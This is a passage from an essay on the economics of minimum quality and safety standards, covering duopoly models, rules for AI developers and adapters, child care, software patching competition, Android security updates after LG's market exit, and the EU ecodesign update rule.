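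The effect of a floor also depends on how firms compete. In some industries, each firm decides how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) shows that a mild floor always reduces total welfare in this case. With the same fixed cost as before, the two firms would choose qualities of 0.252 and 0.090 without a floor. A floor of 0.10 raises buyers' total gain by about 0.0010 but cuts the firms' profits by 0.0014. This is a weak argument against a safety rule, since buyers still gain and the products still improve.

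Scarpa (1998) finds that a minimum quality standard can lower average quality when three firms compete on price. Garella reports that buyers as a whole still gain in Scarpa's model, while every firm's profit drops. Pezzino (2010), in *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms Under Cournot Competition*, finds that a standard raises average quality when three firms compete in quantities. A leader's exit usually leaves several followers, so these three-firm cases are at least as relevant as the two-firm case.

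In Garella's own model, the leader responds to a minimum quality standard by cutting its quality. All buyers prefer higher quality, but each also prefers one of the two brands. Suppose the strongest brand preference is worth 0.25 to a buyer and quality costs the follower 1.5 times as much as the leader. Without a standard, the leader's quality is 0.524 and the follower's is 0.095. A standard of 0.15 lowers the leader's quality to 0.48, because the follower's better product takes some of the leader's customers, and a firm with fewer customers earns less from each improvement. The standard raises the lowest quality on sale, but the average quality of what people buy falls from 0.432 to 0.388.

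Garella also looks at buyers who get only a rough signal of a newcomer's quality. A floor can then matter even if both firms already exceed it, because buyers no longer fear that the newcomer's product falls below it. In one example, the newcomer raises its quality and the established firm lowers its own. In another, where buyers are equally unsure about two similar firms, both can improve. Garella fairly calls these results "rather special", but their assumptions are closer to the market for routers or cameras than those of any model in which buyers see quality perfectly.

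A quality floor can also drive out the better firm. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) models a foreign leader that pays 1.5 times as much for quality as its domestic rival. In the units used here, the leader starts at a quality of 0.171 and the follower at 0.043. The government then sets a floor of 0.0855, half of what the leader already offers. The follower can no longer make a profit as the lower-quality firm, so it raises its quality to 0.25. The leader can't make a profit above or below that level, so it leaves the market.

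The leader exits because of a law it could easily meet, and the follower's product becomes almost six times better. The share of people who buy falls from 80% to 50%. Lutz reports that buyers gain as a group, but by his own formula the floor slightly reduces their total gain from buying, from 0.0319 to 0.0313. The domestic firm gains. *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour* (Lambertini and Scarpa, 1999) also finds that a floor can make it profitable for one firm to force the other out.

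All of these models take the rule as given, but a leader can influence it. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell study a leader that commits to a quality before the government has written its standard. The government responds with a weaker standard, and welfare falls. This is probably partly because some of a standard's benefit comes from making the leader raise its quality, which can't happen once the leader has fixed its design. They conclude that self-regulation by companies may do less good than it seems, and that long delays between passing a law and writing its standards are dangerous.

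### Rules for companies that adapt AI models

Two recent papers apply the same question to AI, where one company often builds a general model and others adapt it for particular uses. The papers reach opposite conclusions about weak rules.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one developer and one adapter. They first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to safety level β<sub>0</sub>, and the adapter raises it to β<sub>1</sub>. In their main example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer's share is δ, the payoffs are:

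developer: δβ<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>²

adapter: (1 − δ)β<sub>1</sub> − (β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)²

Without regulation they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

Suppose a law requires the adapter's product to reach 0.49. Before the law, the adapter added 0.25 whatever the developer did, so the developer's contribution raised the final level one for one. With the law, the adapter has to reach 0.49 even if the developer contributes nothing. If the split stays equal, the developer contributes nothing and earns 0.245. The adapter does all the work and earns 0.005, just enough to stay in the market. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

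That drop is small, but when the two sides split revenue equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor. A floor of 0.38 would therefore cut safety by almost a quarter. When the two sides can bargain over the split after learning of the law, as in the paper, the developer takes 88% of the revenue and does half the work, the adapter earns nothing, and safety again ends up at 0.49.

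Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, every split that gives both sides something has some weak floor on the adapter alone that backfires. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this sense. Rules for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1, safety doubles to 1 and each earns 0.25, more than without any law. Each company would have willingly done more if it could have trusted the other to do the same, and the law makes that trust unnecessary.

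*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms. These firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving wrong legal advice. Safety training data makes accidents rarer. The provider invests in data first, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much data to add.

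Each firm wants a certain total of safety data and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If it wants the equivalent of 100 units and the provider's data is worth 40, it adds 60. A floor of 90 on the firms' products changes nothing. A floor of 120 makes the firm add 80, unless the provider supplies more. Tsoy proves that a floor on the firms' products never reduces the provider's investment and that a floor for the provider never reduces the total. However, strict rules cut everyone's profits, so firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

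Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events seems to explain most of it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two sides fix the split before anyone invests, so the developer can't charge more for a safer model. Once a law makes the adapter responsible for the result, the developer loses little by doing less. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains over the fee after investing, so it can recover part of the money that each unit of safety saves the firms.

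Laufer and colleagues' example supports this explanation. Suppose the adapter instead pays a lump sum, negotiated after the developer has invested, that splits the gain from the deal equally. The developer then contributes 0.25, and the adapter, who now keeps all the revenue from extra safety, adds 0.5, so the product reaches 0.75. A floor below that level changes nothing, so it no longer backfires, although the costs are the same and there is still only one adapter.

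Which model fits better therefore depends on the contract. A company that buys access to a finished model can test it before paying, as in Tsoy's model. A partnership that agrees on revenue shares before training begins is closer to Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy's paper covers only everyday errors that become rarer with more data, not catastrophic risks.

If the provider exits, the firms it supplies could turn to an open-weight model. Tsoy finds that as long as the provider stays, this alternative lowers its fees but not its safety investment. Firms that rely on the open-weight model generally end up with less safety data in total, because nobody upstream adds data that benefits all of them at once. A strict rule on the provider alone could therefore reduce safety by driving it away, whereas a rule on the firms' finished products would still apply to whatever they built next.

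### Child care

Child care offers a real-world test because American states set different minimum standards for child-care centres, such as how many children one member of staff may look after, and change them over time. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, followed individual centres and local markets as these standards changed. Their method, similar to difference-in-differences, controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes common to all of them. Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones.

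The two-firm model explains the first of these patterns well. Suppose the keenest buyer in a poorer area values quality 0.8 times as much as the keenest buyer in a richer one. Quality levels in the model grow with the square of that valuation, so the floor that drives out the follower is 0.096 in the richer area and 0.062 in the poorer one. A statewide floor of 0.08 keeps both firms in the richer area and raises the share of people who buy to about 81%. In the poorer area it drives out the follower, and the share drops to 50%.

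The model fits the evidence on quality less well. It predicts that the average quality of what people buy rises by about 8% in the richer area and 35% in the poorer one, because only the better firm survives in the poorer area. Hotz and Xiao found larger improvements in richer areas. Real child-care markets have more than two centres, and much of the cost of better care is staff time, which grows with the number of children, so a model with a single fixed cost would not fit closely.

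The families who lose out are also easy to miss. In the model, people priced out of the market buy nothing. But a parent with a job still needs child care, and may turn to a relative or neighbour who isn't covered by the rules for centres. Average quality among centres can then rise while some children get worse care than before. The same could happen with devices if a minimum standard for products sold in shops leads people to buy second-hand or from unregulated sellers abroad.

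Some harm also depends on how many people buy a product. Garella describes work by Moraga-Gonzalez and Padron-Fumero in which pollution standards make each product cleaner but may raise total pollution, because tougher price competition increases sales. Likewise, a minimum standard that makes each camera somewhat harder to hijack could increase the number of cameras that attackers can hijack.

A floor works only if firms obey it, and Tsoy assumes that they always do. In the two-firm model with a floor of 0.06, a follower that secretly kept its old quality would gain only about 0.0001, so a small expected fine would deter it. With a floor of 0.096, it would gain about 0.0015, roughly seventeen times as much. A government that tightens a safety rule without spending more on inspections may therefore see fewer firms comply.

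## How software vendors patch when rivals compete or suffer a breach

For most of software's history, the law has set no minimum standard for security, so how quickly vendors fix flaws has depended mainly on what they gain by fixing them. Researchers can measure how long vendors take to patch, which makes software one of the few markets where anyone has tested how rivals affect security.

A vendor can sell a program before removing every flaw because it can send out patches later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models this choice. A car maker that discovers a faulty brake has to repair every car, but a software vendor's cost for a patch is mostly fixed, however many copies it sells. Suppose another month of testing would remove 20 flaws but cost the vendor $1 million in sales. If it can patch the same flaws later for $10,000 each, it spends $200,000 to avoid losing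 $1 million. Releasing early saves the vendor more in a larger market, because a delay would lose more sales while the patches would cost about the same.

The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more launches earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but it also invests more in patching. Losing a rival might therefore lead a vendor to launch its next product with fewer bugs but support it less well afterwards. Studies of patching times can detect only the change in support.

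### Rivals with the same flaw

Programs from different vendors often contain the same flaw because the vendors reuse the same code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used these shared flaws to measure how vendors affect one another. Using data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003, they compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. They separated vendors in the same market, whose customers can compare them, from vendors in other markets that had the same flaw. Both kinds affected how quickly a vendor patched.

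An earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), found that competition from vendors of similar products brought patches forward by 52 days on average, which the paper attributes to customers punishing the slowest vendor. The threat of disclosure brought them forward by another 24 days. This threat exists because attackers can study one vendor's patch to find the flaw, then attack any other vendor's product that still has it.

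Other evidence also suggests that publicity makes vendors patch faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT, an American centre that collects reports of flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. Disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average, and disclosure would cut that to about 40.

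Comparing flaws in this way has an advantage over comparing crowded markets with concentrated ones. A vendor has little control over how many others share a particular flaw, so that number is less likely to reflect how much the vendor cares about security. But a flaw that affects many products may also be more serious or attract more press coverage, and either could speed up patches even without competition.

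### Ten years of browser patches

Studies of airlines, banks, hotels and legal services have also found that competition raises quality. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found something different for web browsers. Browsers are free, so their makers compete for users on quality rather than price. Most earn money by sending users to search engines, which advertisers pay for.

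In Jo's model, *n* vendors each choose a security level *s*. A fraction *B* of all users never switch browsers, and the rest divide themselves among the vendors in proportion to security. A vendor earns *a* from each user and pays φ*s*²/2 for its security. If the vendors differ only in how many loyal users they have, each chooses:

*s* = √((1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/φ)

With no loyal users and *a*/φ equal to 1, the security level is 0.33 with eight vendors, 0.43 with four, 0.47 with three and 0.50 with two. Security is higher with fewer vendors because each one gains more market share from the same improvement. A vendor that makes its browser 1% more secure wins about 0.11 percentage points of the market if it is one of eight equal vendors, and 0.25 points if it is one of two.

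With only one vendor, the level drops to zero, because a vendor that gives its browser away and already has every user gains nothing from improving it. In the two-firm model of price competition, by contrast, the survivor improved its product because it could charge more for a better one.

Jo tested the model on 586 cases in which a vendor fixed a browser flaw between 2007 and 2016. The cases came from three programmes that find flaws, or pay researchers for them, and then tell the vendor privately, so Jo could count the days from that notice to the patch. The average wait was 100 days and the longest was 302. Jo counted a browser as a competitor if it had more than 0.5% of the market, which gave four to eight competitors at any one time. The analysis adjusted for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, the vendor and the general trend towards faster patching.

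In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) used data from 2009 to 2018 and found that vendors released patches about 5 days sooner for each fewer competitor (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10 days). Jo also measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, on which four equal firms score 0.25 and two equal firms score 0.5. A rise of 0.1 on this index was associated with patches 9 to 11 days sooner.

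The true uncertainty is larger than those intervals show, because Jo's standard errors treat the 586 cases as independent. All flaws reported in the same quarter share one value for the number of competitors, so ten years of data contain only forty separate measurements of that number. About three-quarters of the cases involve one browser, Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The data also include only flaws that vendors eventually fixed, so a vendor that stops patching altogether, as makers of phones and routers often do, would disappear from such a dataset instead of lowering its average.

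The pattern changes if one vendor dominates. Jo tested this with a negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts such as numbers of days. For most vendors, having one fewer competitor shortened patching time by about 7%. The same estimates imply that it lengthened patching time by about 21% for a vendor with at least 40% of the market, and by about 59% for one with at least half.

These estimates are less reliable than the 5-day result. Only 13% of the cases involved a vendor with a share of 40% or more, and an ordinary linear regression showed no statistically significant difference between dominant vendors and the rest. In the negative binomial model, vendors also take longer to fix more severe flaws, which contradicts Jo's other estimates. Jo's theory still gives a reason to expect dominant vendors to be slower, because a vendor gains little from speed if its users will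 stay regardless.

### When the strong rival goes

The two sets of findings can both be true because they concern different kinds of rival. Arora and colleagues measured pressure from vendors that have the same flaw. When one of them releases a patch, attackers can learn about the flaw and slower vendors look bad. Jo counted every browser, including those with unrelated code. A new browser written from scratch would add to Jo's count without putting extra pressure on a vendor to fix a particular flaw. But some browsers share code. Chrome's engine, the part that draws web pages, began as a copy of Safari's, so a fix by one vendor could reveal a flaw in the other's browser.

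How vendors earn money may also affect how they patch. A company that sells software loses revenue when a dissatisfied customer leaves, and it can raise its price when a competitor exits the market. A browser maker can't raise its price, and its only reward for better security is a larger share of users.

By Arora and colleagues' figures, losing a strong rival is bad for security. If the leader was the only competitor with the same flaws, the follower loses the pressure that brought its patches forward by 52 days. It also gains customers, and the study found that vendors with 10% higher sales of a product released patches about 2.5 days sooner. If that relationship holds for larger changes, a follower whose sales double would patch about 18 days sooner, recovering only about a third of the 52 days. Its sales would have to grow about sevenfold to recover them all. This calculation is rough,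 partly because large vendors may patch faster for reasons other than their sales.

Jo's estimates suggest instead that the remaining vendors would get a little faster, unless the exit left one of them with around half the market. People who had used the leader's browser could still be worse off. In Jo's data, Mozilla released patches for Firefox about 24 days sooner than Microsoft did for Internet Explorer, after adjusting for other differences. If Firefox had disappeared and its users had moved to Internet Explorer, they would have waited about 19 days longer for a fix, assuming Microsoft sped up by about 5 days. Those users would have been less safe even though the quality floor had risen slightly.

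In Jo's model, all vendors are equally good at security, so there is no leader in the sense used here. We can add one by assuming that security costs each follower four times as much as it costs the leader, and that no users are loyal. If each vendor chooses the security level that maximises its own profit, the results are as follows.

| Market | Leader's security | Each follower's security | Average of what people use |
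|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and two followers | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Leader gone, two followers left | gone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leader and one follower | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Leader gone, one follower left | gone | 0 | 0 |

If two followers remain, they compete for the leader's former users and each improves by about 19%, although the average still falls by almost a third. If only one remains, it stops investing in security. A follower can therefore get worse, as the claim predicts, when the product is free and the exit leaves a single seller. The decline would last until another seller entered. Real vendors would still have some reason to fix flaws, such as fear of regulators or damage to their other products, so their investment would not fall to zero.

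Even with two followers left, security may fall if users become reluctant to switch. In this example, both followers become less secure than before the exit if more than about 29% of users will never change browser. An exit could raise that share, for instance because people who have just had to learn a new browser don't want to learn another.

Neither study includes a case of a secure leader leaving the market. Jo's count of competitors changed when small browsers crossed the 0.5% line as well as when large ones declined, and it never fell below four. The data therefore can't show what happens when the last serious competitor leaves, which is when the model predicts the largest fall.

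A vendor's exit can also increase risk without changing how any vendor patches, because more people end up using the same code. Jo cites a 2003 report in which security experts, including Bruce Schneier, warned that one attack can hit everyone who uses the same system. Quick patches also don't protect people who don't install them. The WannaCry malware spread through Windows computers in May 2017 using a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

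### After a competitor's breach

A breach leaves the leader in the market but changes what people think of it, and perhaps of its competitors. Some customers move to a competitor, which gains without doing anything. Other people conclude that the whole industry is careless, and boards, auditors and regulators start questioning companies that haven't been attacked. Competitors' share prices reflect both effects combined, so an unchanged price may mean that neither occurred or that they cancelled out. Share prices also don't show whether a competitor did anything about its own security.

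Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that companies that had not suffered a breach had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls after a peer was breached. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check its own records and systems. The analysis controlled for unobserved characteristics of each company that change over time, which makes it less likely that the companies were already improving for other reasons. Heavier scrutiny by auditors would normally uncover more weaknesses, so the drop probably reflects better controls.

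This is only indirect evidence against the idea that followers relax when a leader fails, because a company can control its own systems well without making its products secure. It could restrict who can open its customer database and still take a year to patch its product. The breached companies also weren't necessarily the most secure in their industries, so Ashraf's result concerns the failure of peers, which may not be leaders.

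*From Shares to Shields* comes closer to the before-and-after test. It studies companies whose employees own shares through a company plan, using the first notable breach in each industry. Because these breaches happened at different times, companies in industries not yet affected can serve as a comparison group. The study tracks the plan's "active ratio", which reflects how the shares are distributed within the company. A higher ratio was associated with a lower chance of a breach. After the first breach in their industry, peer companies raised the ratio by 3 to 4 percentage points. The direction agrees with Ashraf's, but share ownership is only distantly related to security measures, and companies may also have changed it for reasons related to pay or morale.

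Companies may also tighten security for a year or two and then lose interest, which would matter for whether safety standards ratchet. The reputation model is a reason to expect this.

In the earlier example, a follower had a 20% chance of exposure and would lose half its customers to the leader if exposed, so it needed a margin of $6 per device to make updates worth sending. Suppose the leader then suffers a breach. Journalists look harder at every vendor, which raises the chance of exposure to 40%, but only 30% of customers would now leave, because the leader no longer looks much safer. The follower's expected loss rises from 10% to 12% of future business, so it has slightly more reason to send updates and needs a margin of only $5.

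Two years later, journalists have moved on and the chance of exposure is back to 20%, but the leader's reputation hasn't recovered. The expected loss is 6%, so the follower now needs a margin of $10. A follower that earns $7 per device would have sent updates before the breach and immediately after it, but would stop once the attention faded. A researcher who measured only the first two years would record an improvement. The follower might resume updates if the leader won back its customers' trust. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the improvement last, but the example shows that an improvement soon after a breach doesn't rule out a later decline.

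### Large and small vendors as AI finds more flaws

AI tools that search code for flaws can send vendors far more reports than human researchers did. Arora and colleagues' estimates cover 2000 to 2003 and Jo's data end in 2018, so they describe vendors with fewer flaws to fix. They still suggest that vendor size will matter, because vendors with larger sales patched sooner.

A patch costs the same to develop however many customers use it, so it costs a small vendor more per customer. Suppose two vendors sell similar programs, one to a million customers and the other to 100,000. Each receives 8 flaw reports a month and can fix 10. If AI tools double the reports to 16, each vendor's backlog grows by 6 a month. After a year, 72 flaws are waiting, and a new one waits about seven months unless it gets priority. If hiring staff to fix 6 more flaws a month costs $600,000 a year, the large vendor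 pays 60 cents per customer and the small one pays $6, so the small vendor is more likely to accept the backlog.

Small vendors may also lose the protection of being obscure. Searching for flaws used to take skilled people a lot of time, so they concentrated on popular products. When a search takes little time, less popular products are worth examining too. AI tools can also study a patch and work out the flaw behind it, which should strengthen the pressure that Arora and colleagues called the disclosure threat. That pressure gives vendors with enough engineers a reason to patch faster, but when a vendor is already months behind, it mostly increases the danger to customers.

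AI tools can also write patches, which would lower costs for all vendors, although vendors still have to check that a patch doesn't break anything. Open-source vendors may benefit in particular because outsiders can read their code and offer fixes. In older data, Jo found that browsers with an open-source engine already got patches 17 to 22 days sooner, and Arora, Krishnan and colleagues also found that open-source vendors patched faster.

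A follower that inherits a leader's customers can spread the cost of fixing flaws over more of them. If the small vendor in the example doubles its customers, the cost of clearing its backlog falls from $6 to $3 per customer, so it has more reason to hire engineers. However, the new customers arrive at once, while hiring and training take months, and in the meantime more people depend on a product with a growing list of unfixed flaws.

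## Security updates for Android phones

On most Android phones, several companies have to act before a security fix arrives, and each of them can delay it, whereas a browser maker can send a fix straight to its users. Phone makers also stop sending fixes after a few years, although the phones still work. A maker's record therefore includes both how quickly it passes on fixes and its *support period*, which is how long it promises to keep sending them.

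### How a fix reaches a phone

Google develops Android partly from outside code, such as the open-source Linux software at its core. Each month it publishes a bulletin of flaws and their fixes. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) describes how the phone maker then adds these fixes to its own version of Android, along with any for its own components, and tests the result. If a mobile network sells the phone under its own brand, the network usually has to approve the update too before the owner can install it. Samsung sells so many combinations of model, country and network that each update needs about 20,000 variations. Google's own Pixel phones skip the maker's customisation, and since Android 10 Google has been able to update some parts of the system on other makers' phones through Google Play.

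Some of the delay comes before the bulletin. Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, found that a new Linux release took 137 days on average to appear in a version of Android. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, found that delays persist, with Linux fixes taking a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. That median covers only eight pairs of a flaw and a phone and excludes flaws that Google had not yet fixed on those phones, so the typical delay may be longer. Only three of the 17 flaws they studied had appeared in Android's bulletins, so a maker that follows the bulletins perfectly can still miss serious fixes.

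Buyers can see little about which security fixes a phone has. Its settings show a date, the security patch level, that indicates which security bulletin the maker has caught up with. Each bulletin has two dates. The earlier one covers only Android's own components, and the later one also covers chips and other product-specific parts. Acar and colleagues found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the earlier date and Google the later one, so two phones that both show a March date may have different fixes.

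A buyer also needs to know what the maker will do years after the sale. Thomas and colleagues compare Android security to a "market for lemons", in which sellers know a product's quality and buyers don't. Acar and colleagues found that only Google gave a guaranteed end date for updates to every phone. Samsung and Oppo published lists of supported phones, but being listed guaranteed little. Four American versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold3 went almost ten months without an update while the phone was on the monthly list. Oppo's phones received no updates while on its monthly list.

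### What the measurements show

Thomas and colleagues scored makers from 0 to 10, using data from 20,400 phones and tablets between 2011 and 2015. The score combines three measures:

score = 4*f* + 3*u* + 6/(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>)

Here *f* is the share of a maker's phones free of known critical flaws, *u* is the share running the newest Android version the maker has shipped to any of its phones, and *m* is the average number of known flaws the maker has not fixed on any phone. LG scored highest among the makers with 3.97, ahead of Motorola with 3.07 and Samsung with 2.75. Google's Nexus phones, which other companies built for it, scored 5.17 as a separate group.

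LG's score was less impressive than its rank. On average, only 22% of its phones were free of known critical flaws, against 13% for Samsung. About 70% of LG's lead over Samsung came from *u*, which is lower for makers that update only their best phones. The study grouped phones by the maker's name each one reported, so the Nexus phones that LG built may have raised its score, in which case Google deserves part of the credit.

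Acar and colleagues collected about 367,000 official updates for 599 models, issued between 2014 and 2023. (One of the authors works at Google, which the study uses as a baseline.)

| Maker | Models | Average updates per phone | Average time from first to last update | Average delay after the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | one a month | three years promised | none |
| Samsung | 275 | 16.5 | 757 days | 140 days |
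| Oppo | 72 | 8 | 583 days | 35 days |
| Xiaomi | 223 | 3 | 170 days | 32 days |

Samsung's average delay, the longest in the data, is misleading because it includes 45 models with delays from 72 to 2,112 days. The other 211 models with usable data averaged less than 70 days. The delay also counts only updates that arrived, so a maker that sends three prompt updates and then stops looks faster than one that sends sixteen with some of them late. The times from first to last update are also too low, because many of the phones were still receiving updates when the data ended.

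Updates from the same maker also vary by country and by the age of the phone. Samsung phones on the monthly list got about 38 updates in the five best-served countries, which included Luxembourg and India, with a delay of about 20 days. In the five worst-served countries, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, they got 15 to 17 updates with a delay of about 50 days. Samsung moves phones to quarterly and then twice-yearly updates as they age, and the average delay rises from 25 days to 42 and then 62.

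The end of support matters more than any of these delays. Acar and colleagues estimate that a phone has 76 known, unfixed flaws three months after its last update and 382 after two years, about 50 of them critical. They matched flaws to phones by Android version and chip, so the counts include flaws that probably apply to a phone but that an attacker may not be able to use.

Newer evidence suggests that phones within their support period have gaps too. *The Doom of Device Drivers* (Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 phones that seven makers released between October 2022 and December 2024, looking for 21 known flaws in drivers, the programs through which Android controls a phone's chips. On 59.1% of the phones, the newest software still contained at least one serious flaw for which a fix was already public. The share was 45.5% for Samsung and 67.3% for Xiaomi, but most of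 that difference comes from hardware. Among phones with the relevant components, the shares were 74.1% and 75.0%.

Samsung fixed flaws sooner than Xiaomi. For the most common kind of serious flaw, its average delay was at least four months, compared with almost seven for Xiaomi. Maar and colleagues also found that makers, Xiaomi especially, tended to remove flaws by releasing new models rather than updating old ones, which leaves current owners unprotected. Fixes took more than twice as long to reach phones with MediaTek chips, which many cheaper phones use, as phones with Qualcomm chips. Chip suppliers may therefore cause part of the gap between cheap and expensive phones, and phone makers can't easily hurry them.

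### LG leaves the market

In April 2021, LG (2021) announced that it would close its phone business by 31 July and that software updates would continue for a period that varied by region. Counterpoint Research (2021) reported that the business had lost money for 23 quarters in a row and held less than 2% of the world market. Its share was much larger in the Americas, at 9% in North America and 6% in Latin America, according to figures from the research firm IDC in IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia and IDC* (2021).

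Cheaper brands took many of LG's American customers. Motorola's sales in the United States grew by 131% in 2021, and Counterpoint Research named it as a key company in filling the gap. OnePlus grew by 428% in the first half of the year, partly through a cheap model, the N100, according to HotHardware's *LG's Loss Is Reportedly OnePlus' Gain*. That growth began in January, before LG's announcement, so LG's exit can explain only some of it. In South Korea, Samsung gained the most, rising from 65% to 72% of the market as LG fell from 13% to 6%, according to Lim (2022), *One Year After LG Phone Withdrawal... 'Samsung and Motorola' Filled the Gap*.

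LG was probably not the security leader by then. Its top score was more than five years old and lower than that of Google's own phones. Google and Samsung, which made the longest update promises in 2021, both stayed in the market. LG's exit can therefore show whether cheaper brands relaxed their update practices when a competitor for the same customers left, but not what followers do when the safest maker disappears.

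Any effect from buyers switching brands was small. If all of LG's buyers, who made up 9% of the North American market, had moved to Motorola and the 2015 scores still held, the average score of phones sold there would have fallen by about 0.08 points out of 10 (0.09 × (3.97 − 3.07)).

The table below shows how many years of security updates makers promised, counted from a phone's launch. Unless the text says otherwise, the figures come from the makers' announcements.

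| Maker | Before LG's announcement | Since LG's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 years (2018) | 5 years (October 2021), 7 years (October 2023) |
| Samsung | 4 years (February 2021) | 5 years for top models (February 2022), 7 years for top models (January 2024) |
| OnePlus | 3 years (2018), 2 years for Nord N phones (2020) | 4 years for top models and 3 for Nord N phones (July 2021), 6 years for top models (January 2025) |
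| Xiaomi | No promise for its whole range | 4 years for the 11T (September 2021), 6 years for the Xiaomi 15 (2025) |
| Motorola | 2 years for Moto G phones (2021) | About 4 years (late 2025), 5 years for the Moto G17 in Europe (January 2026) |

Cheaper makers promised longer security support after LG announced its exit, not shorter, though the exit probably didn't cause this. Three months after the announcement, OnePlus lengthened its promise for its cheapest phones, including the kind that LG's former customers were buying. But Samsung had announced its four years of updates in February, before LG's announcement, and Google and the chip maker Qualcomm had announced in December 2020 that new Qualcomm chips would support four years of security updates. OnePlus was also merging its software with that of Oppo, a related company, which gave it fewer versions to maintain.

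Within a year of LG's announcement, OnePlus had extended its security update promises by one year, Samsung by one and Google by two, so OnePlus did not gain on the two larger makers. Samsung isn't a clean comparison, because it also inherited LG's customers, and the makers were watching one another. This also fits a market in which followers respond to the leaders that remain.

Companies can also change their promises more easily than their practice. The best evidence on practice is Xiaomi's average delay in delivering security updates, which Acar and colleagues put at 163 days for the December 2018 bulletin, 40 to 45 days in 2020 and 2021, 38 in 2022 and 25 in 2023. The delay kept falling after LG left, but most of the improvement came earlier. Xiaomi also sells few phones in the United States, where LG's exit mattered most. Acar and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could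 test whether Samsung's delays changed more in Latin America, where LG had customers, than in countries where LG sold little. The data don't cover Motorola or OnePlus, the two brands for which the question matters most.

### The European rule on updates

The European Union (EU) has a rule that looks like a legal floor for updates. The European Commission adopted *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1670* (2023) in June 2023, and it has applied since 20 June 2025. It is an ecodesign rule, meant to make phones last longer and reduce waste, so it also covers batteries, spare parts and resistance to accidental drops. According to the Commission's public summary, it requires at least five years of operating system upgrades after the last unit of a model goes on the market.

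The five years run from the end of sales, so makers would have to support a phone for more than five years after launch. A phone launched in January 2026 and sold until June 2027 would need updates until June 2032, almost six and a half years after launch. A promise of four years from launch would end in January 2030.

However, the legal text applies to makers "if they provide security updates, corrective updates or functionality updates". Those makers must offer the updates free to every unit of the model with the same operating system. Security updates must arrive within four months of the public release of the underlying source code, and updates with new features within six months. Taken literally, the rule requires a maker to share the updates it has but not to produce any.

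According to ITdaily's *5 Years of OS Updates for Smartphones*, Motorola holds that the rule sets no minimum support period and only requires updates to be free, which its updates already were. The company went on launching phones with barely four years of guaranteed security updates. In January 2026, Android Authority's *Motorola is getting away with zero OS updates thanks to regulatory loophole* reported that the new Moto G17 would get five years of security updates in Europe but no new versions of Android. The same article quotes the Finnish authorities, who also concluded that makers don't have to produce new updates but must keep existing ones available for five years after the last unit goes on the market.

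There are good arguments for a stricter reading. The regulation's introduction says that users need to keep receiving updates for a minimum period, even after sales end, and a right to old updates would do little to achieve that. In its non-binding answer *Do Android update requirements cover only minor versions*, the European Commission says that "update" includes new versions of the operating system. It adds that if different hardware is the only obstacle to giving one model an update made for another, the maker may leave out only the features concerned. This implies that makers otherwise have to share updates across models. On that reading, a maker could avoid the duty only by updating none of its phones, which would be very costly for a brand that also sells expensive models but less so for one that sells only cheap ones.

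In December 2025, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2006* (2025) corrected several errors in the ecodesign rule, including the delivery times for spare parts, but did not change its update clause. The European Commission must review the rule by September 2027 and consider longer periods for updates. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may close the gap for security fixes sooner than any revision. It requires makers of connected products to provide free security updates during a support period, although *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) calls its wording on the length of that period vague. The ecodesign rule explicitly covers updates that other EU laws require, so the two laws would work together.

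A maker that updates a phone twice a year will miss the four-month limit for any fix released in the first two months after an update. The limit is also counted from the release of the "underlying operating system", which may not include the chip makers' drivers in which Maar and colleagues found many old flaws.

### Promises outside Europe

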